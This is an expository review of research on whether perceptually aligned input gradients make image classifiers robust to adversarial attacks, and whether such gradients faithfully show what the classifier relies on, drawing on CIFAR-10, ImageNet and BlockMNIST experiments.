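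The first test of the method used points along a straight line in a plane, grouped in six clusters that alternated between two classes. A small network trained with nearest-neighbour targets and one trained normally both labelled every test point correctly. Under $L_2$ attacks of size 15, about two thirds of the distance from a cluster's centre to the midpoint between clusters, the network trained with targets was 75.5% accurate and the normal one 0%. The off-manifold explanation accounts for the gap in this simple case. The normal network's boundary ran close to the line, so an attack could change the predicted class by moving a point a short distance off the line. The other network's targets all pointed along the line, so training discouraged sensitivity to such moves.

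On CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Training | Unperturbed | $L_2$ budget 0.5 | $L_\infty$ budget 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion score | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
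| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every kind of target made the network much more robust. With diffusion targets, it was almost as robust to $L_2$ attacks as a network given $L_2$ adversarial training, and more robust to $L_\infty$ attacks, which neither network had trained against. Its accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 15 percentage points, about twice the drop from $L_2$ adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues also changed images along the gradients, with a large perturbation budget, and judged by eye that the images took on features of the target class.

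When Ganz and colleagues doubled the $L_2$ budget to 1, the network with diffusion targets classified 30.4% of images correctly and the $L_2$ adversarially trained network 18.8%. The comparison favours the diffusion targets because the adversarially trained network had trained at a budget of 0.5. They acknowledged that training it at a budget of 1 would have made it more robust at that budget but much less accurate on ordinary images.

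The method did best relative to adversarial training where adversarial training works poorly. The STL dataset has only 5,000 training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. A network trained on it with diffusion targets was 74.8% accurate on unperturbed images and 66.0% accurate under $L_2$ attacks of 0.5, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for $L_2$ adversarial training. Even class-mean targets gave 58.9% under attack. (An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 is easier to withstand on these images than on CIFAR-10, since it allows only a third as much change per colour value.)

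A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had similar results. With diffusion targets, its accuracy was 85.8% on unperturbed images and 61.0% under $L_2$ attack, compared with 72.8% and 43.0% for $L_2$ adversarial training. Standard training reached 80.5% on unperturbed images, which was also lower than with diffusion targets. Ganz and colleagues suggested that the targets act as a regulariser, which a flexible network needs when it has little data. The cruder targets were much less effective here, with 14 to 15% accuracy under $L_2$ attack.

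Ganz and colleagues also found that as they increased the weight $\lambda$, large perturbations looked more like the target class and the networks became more robust. This is what one would expect if alignment causes robustness, but any side effect of the extra term would also grow with $\lambda$. The weight also complicates the comparison between targets, because they used the best weight they found for each. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this was 1.5 for diffusion targets and 0.2 for the others, so part of the diffusion targets' advantage may come from being usable with a stronger term.

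Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% under $L_\infty$ attacks and from 83.0% to 84.6% on unperturbed images.

### Why one picture per class can be enough

The one-image result is surprising, because an arbitrary photograph of a dog is a poor guide to how a particular cat photograph should change. If a network matched these targets exactly, in length as well as direction, its logits would be

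$$z_t(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_t\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

since the gradient of this expression is $r_t - x$. Read as a hidden density, it says that each class is a round Gaussian cloud centred on a single photograph. Expanding the square gives a term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. What remains is a linear classifier. The gap between its dog and cat logits has the same gradient at every image, one dog photograph minus one cat photograph.

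A linear classifier could not label 79% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so the trained network must have followed the targets only loosely. Its robustness also can't have come from an accurate model of the data, because the targets imply a very unrealistic one. This is evidence against the idea that a classifier needs a good implicit density model to be robust, though the diffusion results suggest that more realistic targets may help.

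All four kinds of target are smooth, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values both in a photograph and in the difference between two photographs. A network with a smooth gradient can't react strongly to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, whereas a standard network, with its noisy gradient, does. The targets might therefore improve robustness because they are smooth, whether or not they point towards the right class.

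One could test whether the targets' perceptual meaning matters by using targets that are equally smooth but carry no information about the class, such as blurred noise, or by using photographs from the wrong class. If those worked as well, the perceptual meaning would be irrelevant. All four kinds of target that Ganz and colleagues used point towards the right class, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it matters.

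### Small gradients and meaningful ones

Ganz and colleagues' method is closely related to gradient penalties, although they distinguished the two because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, with gradient $(1, 0, 3)$, is used on images that all lie in the plane where the third coordinate is 0. An image 1 unit from the boundary within the plane has a margin of only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, because an attacker can also change the third coordinate. To turn the gradient towards $(1, 0, 0)$, training can remove the third weight, which raises the margin to 1, or increase the first weight to 10, which raises it to 0.96. Both changes shorten the gradient relative to the difference in output between the classes. A gradient penalty has the same effect when the cross-entropy keeps that difference from shrinking.

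Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested how far a penalty on length alone can go. They trained a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that uses shifting windows, on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with the loss

$$0.8\, L + 1.2\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\, \|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 4 brightness levels out of 255 and $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the scaling of the input. The penalty thus estimates the most an $L_\infty$ attack can add to the loss. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) gives approximate upper bounds of this kind for both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks.

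The penalised network was 51.6% accurate under AutoAttack at 4 levels and took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training, which reached 56.1%. Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties much less effective, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced this to the ReLU. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent on the penalty isn't guaranteed to work. Under attack, a penalised ResNet-50 was 6.8% accurate with ReLU units and 30.0% with GELU units, a smooth alternative. Switching to GELU made little difference to adversarial training (31.6% and 32.6%).

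Nothing in the penalty refers to what the gradient looks like, yet the penalised network's gradients closely resembled the images. To measure this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the strength of the image's edges there. They then trained another network to align its logit gradients with the edges directly, using a cosine term much like that of Ganz and colleagues:

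| Training | Unperturbed | Under attack | Logit gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Aligning input gradients with image edges gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The experiment is also the closest existing test to the missing control, because an image's edge map is the same for every class. The map shows the outlines, but not how a cat differs from a dog. A target can therefore produce considerable robustness without pointing towards any class.

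The result is otherwise hard to interpret. In principle, a network could satisfy the edge term by adding the same function to all its logits, without becoming more robust. The trained network must have done more than this, because its loss gradient also came to follow the edges. But the edge-aligned network's logit gradients matched the edges best, and it was the least robust of the three robust networks. Its loss gradients matched the edges less well than those of the other two, so the loss gradient seems to be the better guide to robustness here. Attempts to align the loss gradient directly did not work well.

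In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues used a loss that rewards high cosine similarity between the correct class's logit gradient and a target map, and penalises the gradient's length. To make the target maps, they smoothed an adversarially trained network's gradients with SmoothGrad, then set the small values to zero.

The resulting networks were more robust than ones trained only to have small gradients. Smoothed maps also worked better as targets than the raw gradients of the same adversarially trained network, especially against large perturbations. Noack and colleagues concluded that their method does more than copy a robust network, and that the interpretability of the gradients matters. But a smoothed map is less noisy as well as easier to interpret, so we can't tell from the comparison which property helped.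 Ganz and colleagues considered such methods unsuitable for testing whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust, because the targets already contain the results of adversarial training.

These experiments suggest that small, smooth gradients account for much of the robustness, and that such gradients tend to look meaningful on photographs. Alignment with a class may also contribute to robustness, but no one has yet measured how much.

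### Networks with aligned gradients and little robustness

Before Ganz and colleagues, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) had asked whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust, in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, and at first seemed to get the same answer. Their method, borrowed from GANs, used a small adaptor network to recolour the classifier's loss gradient pixel by pixel and a second network to distinguish the result from real training images. The classifier was trained both to label images with a little random noise added and to fool the second network.

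On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 93.9% accurate on unperturbed images, and its gradients visibly resembled the images. Under $L_\infty$ attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, its accuracy was 50.0% with five PGD steps, 27.6% with ten and 15.5% with twenty. This steady fall suggested that a stronger attack might succeed almost every time. Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the accuracy to 0.26% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack.

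Chan and colleagues based their method partly on an inequality from Etmann and colleagues, under which high alignment doesn't guarantee a large margin. They reported that their method beat a gradient penalty, which gave 0.05% accuracy under five PGD steps. They concluded from this that the gradient's appearance matters more than its size. But the network trained with the penalty was slightly more accurate on unperturbed images than the standard one (95.7% against 95.0%), which suggests that the penalty was weak. Later ImageNet results show that a strong penalty on a smooth network can do far better.

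Robustness can also be too slight to show up at the usual budget. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with small $L_\infty$ budgets and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack:

| Training budget | Unperturbed | Attack of 4 levels | Attack of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
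| 1 level | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 levels | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4 levels | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 levels | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even with a budget of 1 level, the gradients visibly followed the image, and large perturbations often turned it into a member of another class. This network has almost no robustness to attacks of 8 levels, but at 4 levels it is far more robust than a standard network, so it isn't evidence that alignment can appear without any robustness. It shows that visible alignment emerges even at a small budget, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, and is weak evidence of how large an attack the network can withstand.

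Aggarwal and colleagues also used such networks to draw boxes around birds in photographs. The network trained at the smallest of three budgets placed 77.9% of its boxes accurately enough, compared with 69.9% at the largest budget and 60.4% for a standard network. So more robustness didn't always make the networks better at locating the birds.

The joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues follows a similar pattern. Its gradients can show parts of cars, and its most robust version had a reported accuracy of 47.6% under $L_\infty$ attacks of up to 8 pixel levels. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced this to 9.9%, but the model was still 48.0% accurate at 4 levels.

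Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made the reverse claim explicit. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" states that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. They built a classifier to support it, without adversarial training:

1. Shrink the image to several resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels for CIFAR-10, and enlarge the copies again.
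2. Add noise and small random changes of position, contrast and colour to each copy.
3. Give all the copies to one network, and read off a prediction from several of its layers.
4. Combine the predictions with a rule that stops any single layer from dominating.

Changing an image by following the gradients of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier produces recognisable pictures of the target class. Under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels, the released version was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. They concluded that the classifier has very little robustness even though its gradients are highly aligned with perception.

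The design may explain part of the alignment. A gradient that passes back through the 4 by 4 copy is roughly constant over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so the low-resolution copies add smooth patches to the total gradient regardless of what the network has learned. The way one searches for an image can also make the result look meaningful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when they built a perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions, even ordinary pretrained classifiers gave interpretable pictures.

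However, the low accuracy may somewhat overstate how often the classifier's labels differ from people's. Some of the successful perturbations were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. But Zhang and colleagues also showed successful perturbations with no clear meaning, and the classifier clearly failed on those.

For comparison, Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that the best competing networks in August 2024 were about 73% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100, again with a budget of 8 levels. These figures came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the most robust network listed by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues was 59.6% accurate at 4 levels. All of these networks used adversarial training. The 24% that Ganz and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with diffusion targets is therefore useful as evidence about the effect of alignment, but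 it was not competitive as a defence against $L_\infty$ attacks.

### Broader similarity to human vision

If gradients that make sense to people helped make a network robust, networks that resemble human vision in other ways might be robust too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 image networks. They took each network's scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with primate brain recordings and human behaviour and also scores them on practical vision tasks. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack at $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 brightness level, small enough that many ordinary networks still got some images right.

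Average scores predicted robustness only weakly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7% at the smallest attack budget and was not significantly related to accuracy at the others. Many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger budgets.

A few benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness, and most of them concerned texture and shape. Networks tended to be more robust if they classified an object by its shape when its texture suggested something else, or if their responses to textures resembled those of early visual areas in the brain. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some high correlations would arise by chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce them in such closely related tests.

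Hoak and colleagues did not measure input gradients, so their results don't directly contradict those of Ganz and colleagues. But their results make it less likely that robustness follows from human-like vision in general. A preference for shape over texture is a narrower property that fits better with the ImageNet experiments, in which gradients that followed object edges went together with robustness.

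## Whether aligned gradients show what the classifier relies on

An aligned gradient is weak evidence of robustness, but it might still be a good explanation. A gradient that traces the outline of a bird shows that the network recognised the bird by its outline only if the gradient is faithful, meaning that it marks the pixels on which the prediction depends. By the standard in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A gradient can meet this standard without resembling any object, as it did for the classifier that relied on one painted corner pixel.

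An input gradient is a derivative, so it accurately describes the effect of very small changes to the image. People usually want to know about larger changes, such as what would happen if part of the object were missing. Suppose a logit is $z = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1\,x_2$ and the image is $(3, 1)$. The gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, which suggests that only the second pixel matters, even though setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the logit by 1 and setting the second to 0 lowers it by only 0.1.

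### Maps that look right whatever the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, progressively randomised the weights of an ImageNet network, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed its attribution maps after each step. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values whenever it passes back through a ReLU, produced sharp maps that hardly changed however many layers were random. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit, although the network had only memorised its training images. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave very similar pictures.

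Plain gradients passed both tests, since they changed when the weights or labels did. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image passed only partly. Their signs became random, but the bird remained visible because the image is part of the map.

A map that passes these tests depends on the network, but it may still rank the pixels incorrectly. A plain gradient can also be easy to interpret for reasons unrelated to any decision. For example, adding the same suitable function of the input to every logit could make any network's logit gradients look like outlines without changing its predictions.

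### Deleting pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test of the ranking itself, called remove-and-retrain:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the attribution map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
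4. Compare the result with that of deleting the same number of pixels at random.

When the highest-ranked pixels are deleted and the classifier is retrained, a better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. A companion test, keep-and-retrain, deletes the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good map should preserve accuracy.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but without it the test can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing the network unfamiliar images. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs was only 0.5% accurate. A network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact ones. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed because it had never seen such images.

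In networks with standard training, deleting the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. This held on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs. It happened partly because the ranking treated pixels with large negative gradients as unimportant. Squaring the gradients before ranking them corrected this and made the ranking slightly better than random.

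### Stronger attacks and better rankings

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied both tests to adversarially trained networks. They first asked why the gradients of these networks look better. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they trained an autoencoder and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to estimate how far the image was from the data manifold. They then attacked each classifier with a large $L_2$ budget. The attacked images were closer to the manifold when the classifier was adversarially trained, and closer still when it had trained against stronger attacks.

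Kim and colleagues treated the difference between the attacked and original images as the loss gradient, but after 40 steps of PGD this difference only roughly approximates the gradient. An autoencoder also reconstructs smooth images more easily than noisy ones, so the shorter distances may partly reflect smoother perturbations. Bordt and colleagues later provided better evidence for the same conclusion with measurements on artificial digits whose manifold they knew exactly.

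Kim and colleagues conjectured an explanation for this result. A standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so the shortest path across the boundary leads off the data manifold. Adversarial training would remove the tilt, making the gradient point towards the other class. Small networks trained on two narrow clouds of points behaved this way, and stronger attacks during training removed more of the tilt. The two Gaussian ridges discussed earlier have the same geometry. However, Ilyas and colleagues later showed that the gradient doesn't always turn towards the other class in more than two dimensions.

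Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many training budgets and ranked pixels by the loss gradient. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks at each level, and scored each map by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for a random ranking. Scores rose with the training budget for both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, except for the plain gradients of $L_2$-trained networks in keep-and-retrain.

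Multiplying the gradient by the image gave higher scores than using the gradient alone. Kim and colleagues expected this because the product estimates a pixel's whole contribution, which is what deleting the pixel removes.

They also found that the networks with the most interpretable gradients by these measures were the least accurate on ordinary images, again except for plain gradients of $L_2$-trained networks in keep-and-retrain. Since a larger budget lowers accuracy and raises the scores, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. For a given score, $L_2$ training lost less accuracy when the test deleted important pixels, and $L_\infty$ training lost less when the test kept them. This roughly matches how the gradients look, which is smooth but spread out for $L_2$-trained networks and sparse but broken up for $L_\infty$-trained ones. Kim and colleagues suggested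 easing the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by pairing adversarial training with attribution methods that estimate whole contributions, or by finding better forms of $L_\infty$ training.

### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli ran a broader test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features*. They ranked pixels by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient, ignoring its sign. For each share $k$ of the pixels, they trained one set of networks on images that retained only the top $k$ and another on images that retained only the bottom $k$. Their measure is the difference in test accuracy:

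$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs at each of several values of $k$, from 5% to 100%:

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
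|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | two hidden layers | positive | positive and clearly higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | two hidden layers | mostly no better than random | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet in 10 groups | ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |

Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets. On house numbers, the top 5% of pixels from a network trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2 brightness levels gave about 40 percentage points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. The pattern also held for three other convolutional designs on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels, networks with standard training scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and networks adversarially trained with a budget of 6 levels scored about 15.

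Without retraining, the results depended on the type of network. Adversarially trained ResNets still did better than standard ones, but the simpler networks had positive scores after either standard or adversarial training.

### A digit and an empty block

Nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a network uses, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the answer is known. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines through it that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. The design resembles Srinivas and colleagues' experiment with a distracting letter A.

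Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently did not depend on it. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both the digit and the null block, while the gradients of networks adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget highlighted the digit and almost nothing in the null block. The same difference appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

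Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one image also shows features that matter in other images. A digit can appear in either position, so a standard network remains sensitive to digit-like strokes in both. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then marked only the digit.

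The standard gradient correctly shows that small strokes added to the null block, the square with lines, would change the network's output. But someone who reads the gradient as a map of important pixels would wrongly conclude that this block had influenced the decision. More elaborate methods gave the same false impression for standard networks, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. So did a method that covers patches of the image and records the change in output.

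In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found that training with a gradient penalty left more leakage on BlockMNIST than their own method. Their method penalises the gradient of the log-sum-exp of the logits, the hidden density discussed earlier. A network can satisfy that penalty by subtracting the same function from every logit, so cleaner logit maps needn't mean that it makes decisions differently. Still, the result suggests that some forms of robust training remove less leakage than $L_2$ adversarial training did.

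### Why a standard network leaks

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified model. Each input consists of blocks, with the signal in one block chosen at random from the first half. The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches weights that make the least confident correct prediction as confident as possible for their total size. Shah and colleagues showed that, for one such solution, the loss gradient is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one contains it in a particular input.

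In the smallest version tested, an input is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 for one class or −1 for the other, and the other nine numbers are 0. The theorem's classifier then amounts to adding up the first five numbers. For the input $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the sum is 1, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, although four of them contribute nothing to the sum. An $L_\infty$ attacker can flip the prediction by lowering all five by just over 0.2 each.

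A more robust classifier would ignore any number between −0.5 and 0.5 and add up only the excess. Its gradient at the same input is non-zero only for the first number, and no $L_\infty$ change below 0.5 can flip the label. The classifier can still respond to a signal in any of the five positions, but only if the signal is strong. As expected, a standard network trained on this data had equal gradients for all five positions, while one trained against changes of 0.35 had a gradient that clearly marked the signal.

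Shah and colleagues conjectured a formula for the best classifier under adversarial training at budgets close to 0.5, and proved that its gradient marks only the signal. The formula can't be exactly right for these ten-number inputs, because it ignores only numbers up to a threshold of one third in size, and an attack of just over 0.4 defeats it. But the proof about the gradient works for any threshold between 0 and 1.

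They also found that, on the four image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. This suggests that leftover starting weights aren't the main cause of the noise in these networks' standard gradients.

### Objections to retraining

DiffROAR tests a network's gradient by measuring the accuracy that a new network can get from the pixels the gradient ranks. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that this assumes both networks learn the same features. The assumption is most doubtful for robust networks because, if Ilyas and colleagues are right, a new standard network uses patterns that a robust network ignores. A high score therefore shows that a robust network's gradient marks informative pixels, but not that the network used them.

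*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. This cue is especially strong for legible maps. If the remaining pixels trace a dog, a network can recognise the dog from their outline, whatever their values. DiffROAR and keep-and-retrain may therefore give a map a higher score simply because it is legible. Remove-and-retrain has the opposite bias, because a dog-shaped hole helps the new network and so lowers the map's score. Kim and colleagues found that scores rose with the training budget in that test too, which the shape of the deletions can't easily explain.

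*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from that in the deletion pattern, and introduces ROAD, a test that is meant to reduce the leak from the pattern and needs no retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that processing a map without information about the network, for example by blurring it, can change its score, and that ROAD does not remove this problem. Robust gradients tend to be smoother than standard ones, so smoothness may account for some of their advantage.

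Redundancy is another difficulty, because if every pixel carries the same information about the label, deleting some has no effect and no ranking is better than another. The value used to replace deleted pixels can also matter. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found problems with using a constant, but Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the deleted CIFAR-10 pixels with random noise instead.

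Most of these objections don't apply to BlockMNIST, because the researchers knew which block mattered and checked that the trained networks ignored the other. But its null block never varies, so it provides little evidence about photographs with changing backgrounds.

### Recent tests without retraining

More recent tests measure the original network directly, and their results for robust gradients are mixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ROAD to compare standard and adversarially trained networks on three datasets, one of which, ImageNette, contains ten easy ImageNet classes. Higher scores mean that accuracy fell faster as they removed the pixels ranked most important:

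| Map and training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, standard | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gradient, adversarial | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients, adversarial | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to plain gradients, but it improved Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets. The ImageNette network was only 12% accurate under attack, so its gradients are a weak test of the effect of robustness. Comparing networks by removing pixels is also difficult, because missing pixels may affect one network less than another however the pixels are ranked.

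Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.0 for standard networks and 3.1 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training thus made the maps much more convincing, but it hardly changed their measured faithfulness, since their ROAD scores on the same two datasets changed by only −0.01 and +0.03.

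Adversarial training made the gradient maps change less when the researchers added noise to the image, but it also made them change more relative to the change in the logits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this kind of instability to the ReLU, because a tiny change in the input can make the gradient jump while the output hardly changes. Bhusal and colleagues reduced the instability by blurring the network's internal activations during adversarial training, which also raised the ROAD score of plain gradients on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19.

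On a set of traffic signs in *Smaller is Better* (2025), an adversarially trained network's gradient maps were less legible but more faithful than those of networks made smaller by pruning. Its maps were noisier, but when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels, its accuracy fell fastest until about half the pixels were gone.

### Which explanations predict faithful gradients

The margin explanation predicts that a robust network's gradient resembles the image, including any parts the network doesn't use. On BlockMNIST, the gradient would then show the null block as clearly as the digit, but the gradients of the adversarially trained networks did not. The optimal-transport version fits this result better, because the optimal plan would pair a 0 with a 1 in the same position, and the null block would cancel in the difference between the two images. However, that theory covers only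 networks trained with a transport loss.

If robust training only brought gradients closer to the data manifold, they could still highlight a background that varies naturally. Srinivas and colleagues make the stronger claim that robust gradients lie on the signal manifold, which predicts that the gradients are faithful as long as the network relies on the informative parts of the input. Shah and colleagues considered their results consistent with the manifold view, because adding digit strokes to the null block would produce an image unlike any in the data.

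The hidden-density and energy-based explanations predict legible logit gradients, but not necessarily faithful ones. A model of which images are probable must also account for the null block, although it is irrelevant to the label. The block's contribution cancels only in the log-probability gradient.

Smoothness alone doesn't predict faithfulness either. In the ten-number example, the classifier that leaks is linear over the whole dataset, so its gradient is the same at every data point. A penalty on the gradient's length, however, favours a classifier with a threshold. To give an output of 1, the sum needs a gradient of length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, while a classifier with a low threshold needs one only slightly longer than 1.

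If standard networks rely on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, the networks' gradients should also be faithful, even if people can't interpret them. The negative DiffROAR scores of standard ResNets are evidence against this, but not decisive, because deleting most of the pixels could destroy a faint pattern spread over many of them. The BlockMNIST results are stronger evidence against it, because the gradients of standard networks highlighted a block that the predictions did not depend on.

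Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of purification fits that result best, because in their model adversarial training removes patterns from the gradient that the image doesn't contain. In the ten-number example, the unused positions represent these absent patterns, and a threshold removes them from the gradient. If the theory is right, a robust gradient is faithful because the network no longer responds to faint traces of features that the image lacks. The gradient is also legible if people can recognise the features that remain.
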